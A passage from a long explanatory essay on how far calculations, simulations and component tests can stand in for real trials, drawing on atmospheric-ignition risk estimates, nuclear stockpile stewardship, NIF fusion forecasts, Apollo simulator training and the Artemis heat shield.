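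The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose. It fell to about 1.6, an uncomfortably narrow margin, at over 100 billion degrees, but a bomb could not produce such heat. Heating a large enough ball of air that much would require splitting every atom in about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material. At Trinity, roughly one kilogram underwent fission. The report still called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it.

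Researchers ran those experiments at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the early 1950s. They used an accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another and found that the nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed. This component test answered the question without risking the atmosphere, because the danger depended on what happens when two nuclei meet. But it came several years after the first explosions, too late to inform the decision to go ahead.

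Wiescher and Langanke also note that the report left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the share of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction releases too little energy to spread a fire, so the report's conclusion was still correct, but three experts who had thought hard about what a bomb does to nitrogen had missed one of its effects.

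### The reaction that mattered

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, though published accounts of the prediction range from 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it produced a large part of it.

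Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Castle Bravo was a trial, and it revealed the missing reaction, but the organisers had used the faulty prediction to judge which areas would be safe. A trial is a safe way to correct a model only if the model is already roughly right about how bad the trial could be. More runs of the same calculation would not have helped, since they all treated lithium-7 as inert. Laboratory measurements of how it reacts with fast neutrons could have revealed the problem, but the designers didn't think they needed them.

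The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that the scientists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. Luck may have played a part, but the two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction, so an omission could easily make the real explosion larger than expected. LA-602 was meant to give an upper limit. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted at every collision, which allowed in advance for many of the possible mistakes about how nitrogen fuses.

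### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can show that a disaster is very unlikely, but only if the calculation itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(X \mid \text{not }A).$$

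The total risk is the chance that the argument is right times the risk if it is right, plus the chance that it is wrong times the risk if it is wrong. A safety report usually gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if the argument is right.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we think the chance of disaster is still only one in 1,000. Then

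$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster threatened the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues were writing, expected deaths would rise from about 6 to about 6,500.

The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If engineers calculate a 10% chance that a bomb will fail, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating the risk of igniting the atmosphere than for estimating whether Little Boy would work.

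How often similar work turns out to be wrong gives a very rough estimate of the chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of doses are wrong, even though a slip in simple arithmetic can kill. Physicists are probably more careful than the average author or nurse, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 30 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

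Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, physicists considered whether it might create an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, largely because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. They used evidence about when planets form to address this problem, and the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion.

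The case supports Ord and colleagues' warning that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so $P(X \mid \text{not }A)$ may be very small. This is by far the harder probability to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. In the example above, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total risk to two in a billion. Raising it to one in ten increases the total to one in 10,000. We can't use past cases to determine which value is right, because the disasters in question have never happened.

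Leaving out a number because it is so hard to justify amounts to setting it at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that managing risk unavoidably involves rough and disputed expert judgements whenever people have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A very precise figure can be more misleading than a rough one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that it would create a disastrous black hole. Such a number can describe what follows from a theory, but nobody can be that sure that the theory is right and that they have applied it correctly.

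If a calculated risk of 10% is flawed, the true risk may be just as likely to be lower as higher, but a risk of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though we can't completely prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

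Planners can reduce the second term by finding another argument that would hold even if the first failed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rest on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, however carefully people check the rest. The most valuable component test is therefore often one that checks a shared assumption, as when the Oak Ridge researchers measured how readily nitrogen fuses.

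## Can computation replace nuclear tests once they stop?

The scientists at Trinity had no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from, but their successors had many. The United States conducted 1,054 tests between 1945 and September 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Congress then imposed a temporary moratorium, which successive presidents have continued. Since then, the weapons laboratories have had to judge without nuclear tests whether ageing warheads would still work.

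The United States maintains its nuclear weapons without test explosions through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which began in 1993. It combines computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of past tests. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command report to the president and Congress on the condition of the weapons.

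Some of the experiments are *subcritical*, meaning that scientists shock plutonium with conventional explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 by May 2024 and plans to do three a year by the end of the decade. These experiments show how plutonium moves under extreme pressure but not how a chain reaction would then develop, so scientists need computer codes to connect the two.

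The codes used to depend heavily on the tests. In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006), Goodwin and Juzaitis, who managed weapons research at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, describe how designers worked before 1992. Many of the older codes got some of the physics wrong or left it out, so designers multiplied the results by whatever factor made them match the tests. This worked best for limited interpolation, or estimating what would happen between two cases they had already tested.

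Such factors can hide mistakes, as calibration does in groundwater models. With faster computers, the laboratories could calculate more from basic physics and rely less on the factors. They check the new codes against the old tests, which is a weaker check than predicting a new test because modellers who already know the result can keep adjusting a code until it fits.

### Margins and uncertainties

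In 2001 the laboratories adopted a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which the National Academies describe as a framework for supporting decisions. Experts divide a weapon's operation into stages and list the ways each could fail. For each stage, they work out the required range for some quantity, such as the energy released.

The margin, $M$, is the distance between the expected value and the edge of that range. The uncertainty, $U$, is how far wrong the experts might be about both. Goodwin and Juzaitis call $M/U$ the confidence ratio and say it should be well above 1 at every critical stage.

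The real figures are secret, but suppose that the first stage of a bomb has to release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and that designers expect it to release 8. The margin is 3. If the expected output could be wrong by 1 unit and the requirement by 0.5, then

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{8 - 5}{1 + 0.5} = 2.$$

Now suppose that ageing reduces the expected output to 7, and the possible error in this figure grows to 2 because nobody has exploded such an old bomb. The ratio falls to 2/2.5, or 0.8. The laboratory could raise the margin, for example by more frequently replacing the tritium gas that boosts the explosion. It could also run experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

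The ratio depends on how people combine the errors. Goodwin and Juzaitis add them, which is cautious because it assumes that all the errors fall in the same direction. If the two errors in the first example were independent, a statistician would normally combine them as $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.1$, giving a ratio of about 2.7 for the same bomb.

The calculation omits any failure that nobody has listed. Castle Bravo's designers could have calculated an excellent ratio while still treating lithium-7 as inert. Goodwin and Juzaitis consider these "unknown unknowns" the most daunting problem, and they expected a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They recommend reviews by outsiders and by "red teams", separate groups that can question everything the designers did and make their own calculations. This works only if the red team's blind spots differ from the designers', but everyone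 involved has learned from the same 1,054 tests.

### Judgement that designers learned from tests

People have to decide which failures belong on the list and how large each uncertainty is. Before the moratorium, the laboratories relied on the judgment of designers who had taken part in many successful tests, and they used further tests to train new designers, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006).

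The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this kind of judgement might disappear without tests. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. If designers need tacit knowledge and acquire it mainly through tests, it will fade as they retire, even if every document survives. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test turned 64 in 2026. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that nuclear weapons could even be partly "uninvented" through this loss of knowledge.

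Physicists badly underestimated how much practical skill a bomb would require, according to a research summary in The Independent. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems.

This shows that designing weapons took skill, but not that people could learn the skill only from nuclear explosions. Little Boy worked even though its designers had never seen a nuclear test. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* cites the bomb as evidence that laboratories could certify some new designs without testing them. But Little Boy was a simple gun-type bomb, whereas a modern warhead uses one nuclear explosion to set off another and leaves much less room for error.

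Designers can still practise by predicting the results of subcritical and laser experiments and finding out where they were wrong. This should teach them to distrust their codes, but it is harder to know whether it teaches them where the codes fail for a complete weapon, since they never see one explode.

### The laser that did not ignite on schedule

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, California, provides the clearest measurements of how well such codes predict. It fires 192 laser beams at a target to compress a millimetre-wide capsule of hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. The experiment achieves *ignition* if fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered, which physicists call a gain above 1.

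Livermore's codes predicted ignition by 2012, but scientists ran more than 120 experiments with a layer of frozen fuel over eight years, and none ignited. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that the output was also well below expectations.

No earlier experiment had come close to the conditions the codes were simulating. Nova, Livermore's previous large laser, had an energy of 120 kilojoules, according to a timeline by Kustowski (2023), a member of the Livermore team. NIF reached 1.85 megajoules in 2012, about 15 times as much.

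In August 2021 one shot came close, releasing 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 0.7. Attempts to repeat it gave less energy. These disappointing repeats were useful, because they showed how much the result varied when the design stayed the same. The Livermore team used them to forecast a new design, in steps that *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* outlines:

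1. In October 2022 the team had tens of thousands of simulations of the August 2021 shot, each with slightly different inputs, such as the laser's fluctuations or unwanted early heating of the fuel.
2. They compared the simulations with measurements from that shot and its repeats. With Bayesian statistics, a method for updating probabilities on evidence, they gave more weight to the inputs that best explained what had happened.
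3. This gave them a statistical model of how conditions vary from shot to shot. They modified it slightly for the new design, which used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

Simulating every combination of inputs would have taken too long, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the simulations and quickly estimate results for inputs that nobody had simulated. Mindplex's *A new AI model for nuclear fusion predictions* puts the number of training simulations at 150,000. The measurements were essential because even very good simulations "are not perfect representations of our experiments", as the physicist Brian Spears said in an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

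On 5 December 2022 the new design released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the team's model had given ignition a probability of more than 70% beforehand. Mindplex gives the figure as 74%. Earlier accounts gave more modest figures. Imperial College London's talk announcement, *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives the forecast a week before the shot as around 50%. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* quotes Livermore's director, Kim Budil, as saying "better than 50%" at the press conference.

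One success can't show which forecast was better, because ignition was only about one and a half times as likely with a true chance of 74% as with 50%. Either forecast was still a great improvement on 2012, and far higher than the chance the team had given any earlier design.

The team successfully predicted a shot very similar to ones it had already fired. The new design used 8% more laser energy than the August 2021 shot, whereas the step from Nova to NIF was a fifteenfold increase. The forecast went slightly beyond past results, since no earlier shot had a gain above 0.7. But the model was accurate because it had been corrected using real shots, many of which had failed. This is good evidence that a model can predict the next trial after a long series of similar ones, but not that it could do so without them.

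NIF's failure in 2012 does not mean that warheads would fail too. NIF had barely enough energy for ignition, so a small flaw in a capsule could determine whether it ignited. In the terms used for warheads, its margin was smaller than its uncertainty. Weapon designers can leave a much wider margin, and they have the results of a thousand nuclear tests.

### The argument over testing in 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that the United States would resume nuclear testing, as The Foreign Service Journal's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* (2026) recounts. His stated reason was that other countries were testing. The laboratories had completed their annual certification on 22 September.

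The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests would involve the other parts of a weapon and would be "noncritical explosions". Republic World's *'Made No Decision...'* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told the Senate in March 2026 that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground nuclear explosions, and he repeated the American charge that Russia and China test in secret, which both deny. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons, set off an explosion in Nevada using only chemical explosives, to help detect other countries' tests.

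The case for testing is also technical. *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, points out that the Cold War tests used fairly new warheads. The youngest American warhead is now 36 years old, and there are no tests of plutonium that old to check the codes against. Peters quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, as saying that scientists do not know how long the existing plutonium cores will remain acceptable.

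The objection is fair, because each year the warheads differ a little more from the ones that were tested. Laboratories can examine old plutonium directly and shock it in subcritical experiments, which reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

Peters compares the arsenal to a 1980 Cadillac that has stood in a garage for decades, which any sane person would test-drive before crossing the country. Unlike a test drive, a nuclear test destroys the warhead, so people have to infer from it how the others would perform. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in ten would fail, they would need 29 tests without a failure, because $0.9^{29}$ is about 0.05. One or two tests would mainly help to correct the simulation codes.

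New warheads raise the same problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is developing the W87-1, the first warhead since 1992 in which every component is newly made. The laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2025) says the warhead needs no nuclear test because it uses a tested nuclear design. The laboratory is also carrying out many tests of complete systems and hundreds of smaller tests, all without a nuclear explosion. Officials made a similar case for the W93, a submarine warhead, in testimony reported by The Washington Times (2024), calling it a new warhead "based on existing designs".

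The designers of both warheads are staying close to what earlier tests covered, much as the NIF team did in 2022. The details are secret, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how close. The government is also considering less familiar weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, finds signs of three novel designs in the NNSA's budget request, one of them probably a bunker-busting bomb. Livermore wants to widen the range of weapons it can certify without nuclear tests. The further a design departs from the tested ones, the more its certification will resemble the forecast that failed in 2012.

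More component tests would help. The startup Pacific Fusion is building a plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to a Wall Street Journal report that nuclear-news reposted as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). The developers expect to finish the plant by the end of the decade.

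Hecker has doubts about old plutonium but argues against the United States resuming nuclear tests. The United States has conducted many more tests than Russia or China and has much better computers, so he thinks a new round of testing would help those two countries catch up. His argument assumes that simulation codes depend on data from real explosions, since otherwise having conducted more tests would give the United States little advantage.

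## Does practising failures prepare a crew for the ones nobody foresaw?

When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began their descent to the Moon on 20 July 1969, nobody had landed a crewed spacecraft there, but they had spent months in simulators where instructors repeatedly introduced faults. If practice builds the ability to recover, it should have helped them with surprises as well as with the faults they had rehearsed. Spaceflight is a good place to check this because NASA recorded what its crews practised and what went wrong.

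### Cockpits driven by computers

NASA spent heavily on simulation because it had time and money for only a few development missions, so each one had to succeed (Gilbert, 1973, *Apollo Experience Report*). Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973), in a crew training report also titled *Apollo Experience Report*, add that test pilots can start with easy flights and learn as they work up to hard ones, but a space crew is committed to the whole mission at lift-off.

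The main simulators copied the cockpits of the command module, which carried three astronauts to the Moon and back, and the lunar module, which took two of them down to the surface. The switches felt like the real ones, and films and scale models supplied the views through the windows. Computers calculated how the engines, fuel cells and radar would behave, since there were no working spacecraft systems behind the panels. One of these computers ran the same program as the spacecraft's guidance computer. To practise a whole landing, NASA linked both cockpits to Mission Control in Houston, which required ten large computers to stay synchronised.

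At the peak, about 175 contractors maintained the software of the five main simulators and another 200 maintained the hardware. They made more than 30 changes a month to keep up with changes to the spacecraft. Earlier in the programme they had fallen behind. According to Solarviews' *Crew Training and Simulations*, the astronaut Gus Grissom was so annoyed by the differences between the trainer and the spacecraft that he hung a lemon on the trainer.

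Astronauts logged 29,967 hours in Apollo simulators up to Apollo 15, more than 80% of those hours in the two main types. The crews of the landing missions spent just over half their training time in simulators. For Apollo 11, astronauts and flight controllers held 18 days of joint exercises.

A simulation supervisor and a small team ran these exercises, introducing faults without warning the trainees. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, calls simulation a game of "what-if's" in *What Made Apollo a Success?*. Solarviews reports that instructors could create every conceivable type of emergency. But they could not create emergencies they had not thought of because, as Schelling pointed out, nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

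### The wrong abort

Monash Lens' *Koos control* describes the simulation that the supervisor, Richard Koos, and his team ran on 5 July 1969, eleven days before the launch of Apollo 11. Two astronauts, Dave Scott and Jim Irwin, were bringing the simulated lunar module down when its computer showed a 1201 alarm. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer in Mission Control, had never seen that code. He turned to Jack Garman, a computer engineer on his support team, and they learned from the manual that the computer was overloaded. They could not tell whether it could still land the spacecraft, so they recommended an abort, and the flight director, Gene Kranz, called off the landing.

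Koos told them afterwards that they had been wrong. When the computer was overloaded, it dropped its least important tasks and restarted without losing the data it needed to steer. Everything else had been working. Kranz then had Bales and Garman go through every possible alarm and decide which required an abort, and Garman wrote out the answers by hand.

Fifteen days later, Armstrong reported a 1202 alarm during the real descent. It was closely related to 1201 and was on Garman's list, so the controllers told the crew to continue. More 1202s and some 1201s followed. Low explains that the controllers could also compare the spacecraft's path as measured by two onboard guidance systems and by tracking stations on Earth, which showed that the computer was still steering correctly.

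Koos's exercise had prepared the controllers for the alarms, but it had not included the fault that caused the real ones. An electrical mismatch made the radar that the crew would need for rejoining the command module send the computer a stream of meaningless signals, and handling them took up more than a tenth of the computer's time. Engineers had seen the problem once in ground testing and documented it around the time of Apollo 5, an uncrewed flight in January 1968, but they chose to keep the existing hardware. The crew simulators could hardly have shown the problem, because they contained no real radar.

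Monash Lens says Apollo 11 would almost certainly have aborted without the exercise. Low says only that the alarms might have led to an abort if the team had been less well prepared. We can't rerun the landing, but the evidence is better than usual because the same three people faced nearly the same problem twice, aborting on 5 July and continuing on 20 July.

The experience of 5 July was not enough by itself, because it taught the controllers about one alarm and a different one appeared first over the Moon. They were ready for it because Kranz had treated the mistake as a reason to study all the alarms.

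### Many causes, fewer effects

A spacecraft can break in an enormous number of ways, but many of them present similar problems to the people responding. A crew that has lost electrical power needs to restore it or manage without it, whether the cause was lightning, a leak or a bad switch.

Suppose instructors have a 30% chance of thinking of any given fault, independently of the others. If ten different faults could cause an emergency, the chance that the instructors miss all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. The crew will therefore almost certainly practise that emergency, though perhaps with a different cause from the one they later face. If only one fault could cause it, the instructors have a 70% chance of missing it. Practice should therefore help a good deal with unforeseen causes of emergencies that can arise in many ways, and much less with emergencies that can arise in only one or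 two.

Apollo 12 fits this pattern. Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* describes how lightning struck the spacecraft 36.5 seconds after lift-off and disconnected all three fuel cells. Many readings in Mission Control stopped making sense. John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical system, remembered seeing the same readings about a year earlier, during a ground test that had nothing to do with lightning. He told the crew which switch to move, and the readings came back.

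Apollo 13 is the most famous example of a crew coping with the unexpected. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded about 320,000 kilometres from Earth, and the command module lost nearly all its power. The three astronauts survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat.

The Apollo 13 explosion was a surprise, but controllers had seen a similar effect in an exercise before Apollo 10, when instructors made the fuel cells fail at almost the same point in the flight. The controllers could not get the lunar module running in time, and the simulated crew died. Many people dismissed the case as unrealistic because so many things had to fail at once. The lunar module controllers still worked out procedures for using the module as a lifeboat, which gave them a head start in the real emergency.

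The simulators were also useful after the explosion, when flight controllers were improvising procedures that nobody could have tested in advance, such as how to restart the command module on the little power left in its batteries. Solarviews reports that astronauts in Houston tried such procedures in the simulators before Mission Control sent them to the crew. The astronauts in Houston could get a step wrong and start again before the crew made their only attempt at it.

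This worked because the journey home took about three and a half days, and because signals from the spacecraft showed which equipment still worked. There was no time for anything similar during the Apollo 11 landing, which lasted about 12 minutes. The simulators' cockpits were warm and dry, whereas the real command module had become so cold that water condensed on its panels. The crew could only find out whether the damp would cause a short circuit by switching the module on, and no short circuit occurred.

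### Why a fixed cockpit was not enough

Steering the lunar module over the last few hundred feet was hard to practise in a simulator that did not move, and the simulated view was also a problem. The first version showed a model of the lunar surface with three generic kinds of terrain, and NASA judged it inadequate for training. Technicians replaced it with an accurate 1:2,000 scale model of the chosen landing site, which a television camera viewed through a moving probe. But when the simulated sun was more than 18 degrees above the horizon, the probe's shadow covered the spot where the astronauts were trying to land.

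The Moon's weak gravity also makes flying different. A pilot who is hovering on a single downward-pointing engine slows down by tilting the craft backwards. At constant height, the sideways acceleration is

$$a = g \tan\theta,$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity and $\theta$ the angle of tilt. To lose one metre per second of speed every second, the pilot has to tilt the craft by about 6 degrees on Earth and about 32 degrees on the Moon. An instrument panel can display that angle, but it can't get a pilot used to the feel of leaning back so far near the ground.

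NASA therefore built the lunar landing training vehicle, an open metal frame with a seat, rockets and a jet engine pointing downwards. The jet supported five-sixths of the vehicle's weight, so the vehicle flew much as the lunar module would on the Moon. Astronauts used it to practise about the last 150 metres of the descent.

The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle was dangerous. Armstrong had to eject from an earlier version in May 1968, moments before it crashed. In a fixed simulator he could have crashed unhurt and tried again. NASA kept flying the vehicles because fixed simulators did not faithfully reproduce the landing, the part of the mission where a mistake was most likely to kill.

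Armstrong soon needed the skill. According to Monash Lens, air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft pushed them apart slightly faster than planned, and the lunar module was on course to land in a field of boulders. He took over the steering, flew past the boulders and landed more than six kilometres beyond the target, with well under a minute of fuel left. Nobody had to foresee the air in the tunnel, because flying to a clear spot works whatever has put the craft off course.

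### One new step at a time

NASA also split the journey to the Moon into separate flights, so that only part of it was new each time. It had already brought two spacecraft together in orbit during the Gemini missions, which *plan train fly* (NASA, 2013) describes as a key source of data for planning lunar trajectories. Low lists the flights that followed.

| Flight | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
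| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | Saturn V rocket; heat shield under simulated lunar-return conditions (no crew) |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar module in space (no crew) |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Repeat flight of the Saturn V (no crew) |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in the command module |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew in orbit around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew in the lunar module, near the Earth |
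| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Both spacecraft at the Moon, without landing |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing, work on the surface and take-off |

Low says that planners tried to learn as much as possible on each flight without asking more of the equipment or the people than they could handle. Planners could also attempt too little, because every crewed flight risked lives and one that taught little was a poor use of that risk.

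After Apollo 9, NASA considered attempting the landing next. Low and his colleagues decided that too much was still unknown, including how the lunar module would behave in deep space and how well two spacecraft could work together around the Moon. NASA flew Apollo 10 to find out, which let the Apollo 11 crew concentrate on the remaining unknowns.

The flights kept revealing faults that ground testing had missed. Engineers had already removed many bad parts, and in one series of tests, 10.3% of components that were otherwise ready for installation failed when heated and cooled. Even so, Low counts 38 anomalies on Apollo 10. None was disastrous, and engineers explained or fixed them all before Apollo 11. An unmanned flight can be valuable even when it seems redundant. Apollo 4 had gone almost perfectly, but its repeat, Apollo 6, suffered major failures from defects in the rocket's propulsion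 and the spacecraft adapter.

### A ground test that was too harsh

Training does not help with a failure that leaves the crew nothing to do, such as a capsule's heat shield burning through during re-entry. Krishna (2026), in *Artemis II's last test*, points out that NASA's Orion capsule, built to take astronauts back to the Moon, has no backup for its shield. Engineers have to get the shield right through calculation and testing, but on Orion's first flight to the Moon it did not behave as they had predicted.

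The shield is made of Avcoat, a resin containing silica fibres. When heated, the resin breaks down into gas and a charred outer layer. The gas carries heat away, and the char gradually wears off. Marín (2026) explains in *Artemisa II* that workers injected Avcoat by hand into the cells of a honeycomb for the Apollo missions and for an Orion test flight in 2014. NASA then switched to 186 moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect. The blocks also turned out to let less gas through. While Apollo was still flying, Low had warned that any change, however simple, cancels all earlier test and flight experience.

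In late 2022 Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission. It came home by a *skip entry*, dipping into the upper atmosphere, rising out of it and then making its final descent. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* compares this to skipping a flat stone across water. The capsule landed safely and the cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, but engineers found more than 100 places where char had broken away from the heat shield in pieces.

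NASA traced this to trapped gas. Between the two dips, the outside heating eased, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. Char formed more slowly and was not porous enough to let the gas escape, so pressure built until the material cracked.

Before the flight, NASA had tried to imitate a skip entry on the ground, but its tests used much fiercer heating than the capsule met in flight. The fierce heat quickly produced porous char, which released the gas, so the blocks suffered less damage than they did under the milder heating of the real entry. A test harsher than reality is cautious only if harsher conditions always do more damage. The scientists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere also exaggerated the danger on purpose, and that was safe only if the same assumption held.

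Engineers used sensor readings from the Artemis I shield to recreate the same heating, including the lull, in an *arc jet*, a facility that blasts samples with very hot gas, and the Avcoat cracked. They also compared permeable and impermeable sections of a single test block. A few areas of the returned shield happened to be permeable, and none of them had cracked. The investigation included 121 tests, and an independent panel agreed with its conclusion about the cause.

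NASA would have struggled to run the right test before the flight, because engineers knew which conditions to copy only once the flight had measured them, and they had to improve the arc jet before it could copy them accurately. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) makes the broader point that people cannot reproduce many features of spaceflight on the ground or model them adequately.

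### Flying the same kind of shield with a crew

By the time NASA understood the problem, the capsule for the next mission, Artemis II, already had its shield attached. That shield was even less permeable than the first. Krishna reports that NASA had made it that way so that engineers could more easily test its bond to the capsule. Replacing it would have delayed a programme that was already late.

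In December 2024, NASA (2024) announced that four astronauts would fly with the existing shield and that Orion would follow a different path through the atmosphere. The new path had a much gentler skip. According to Marín, it was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, giving gas less time to build up.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, objected that NASA did not really understand the cause. He told Krishna that the agency had no validated model combining all the relevant physics, and he wanted more outside researchers to review the work. The Inspector General had warned that NASA would struggle to show that a change reduced the danger unless it understood the change's side effects.

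Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, examined the same investigation. He agreed with Camarda that the physics was incomplete, since nobody can fully recreate a re-entry on Earth, but an analysis of the worst case persuaded him. NASA calculated that even if a whole block came off, the carbon-fibre structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. This was still a calculation, but it did not depend on the trapped-gas explanation, so NASA would have had to be wrong about both for the crew to die.

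Pope, a critic interviewed by Scientific American, thought the mission would probably succeed but still objected to the risk. NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew. His position is coherent, because most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

### What one safe return proves

Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026, entering the atmosphere at almost 11 kilometres per second. On 15 October, NASA (2026) published an analysis confirming that its heat shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports 9 places where char had broken away, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

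The crew's survival says little about who was right. Suppose one expert had put the chance of a fatal failure at 1% and another at 20%, and that we had no idea which of them to believe. After one safe flight, the probability that the first expert is right rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.80} \approx 55\%.$$

It would take 14 safe flights in a row to raise it to 95%. Pope expected Artemis II to succeed, so its success can't refute him. Before each of the two space shuttle disasters, other shuttles had returned safely with the same kind of damage that later destroyed one.

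The count of damaged places is much better evidence. Before the flight, Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, predicted some loss of char but far less than on Artemis I. NASA (2026) reported that the first inspection after the landing found that the damage also matched the arc jet tests. A less permeable shield came back in much better condition, which would be hard to explain if the skip had not been the main problem. The shorter exposure to heat might have reduced the damage for some other reason, but the exposure fell by only about a third, while the number of damaged places fell by 91%.

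Still, NASA has flown each path only once, so nobody knows how much the damage would vary between flights on the same path. The evidence also covers only a gentle skip with the old Avcoat blocks. NASA said in 2024 that crews returning from Moon landings would need the full skip entry, and it is making the Avcoat in later shields more permeable. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* reports that Artemis IV will be the next mission to face a similar re-entry. Unless NASA adds an uncrewed test first, astronauts will be aboard when the new material makes its first return from the Moon.

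## How well have wargames anticipated real opponents?

Wargame designers have to guess what an enemy will do, just as NASA's instructors had to guess which parts of a spacecraft might fail, but an enemy looks for something the designers haven't thought of. In a few cases, officers played a game about a particular war or battle before it happened, so we can compare the game with what the enemy did.

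### How a professional wargame runs

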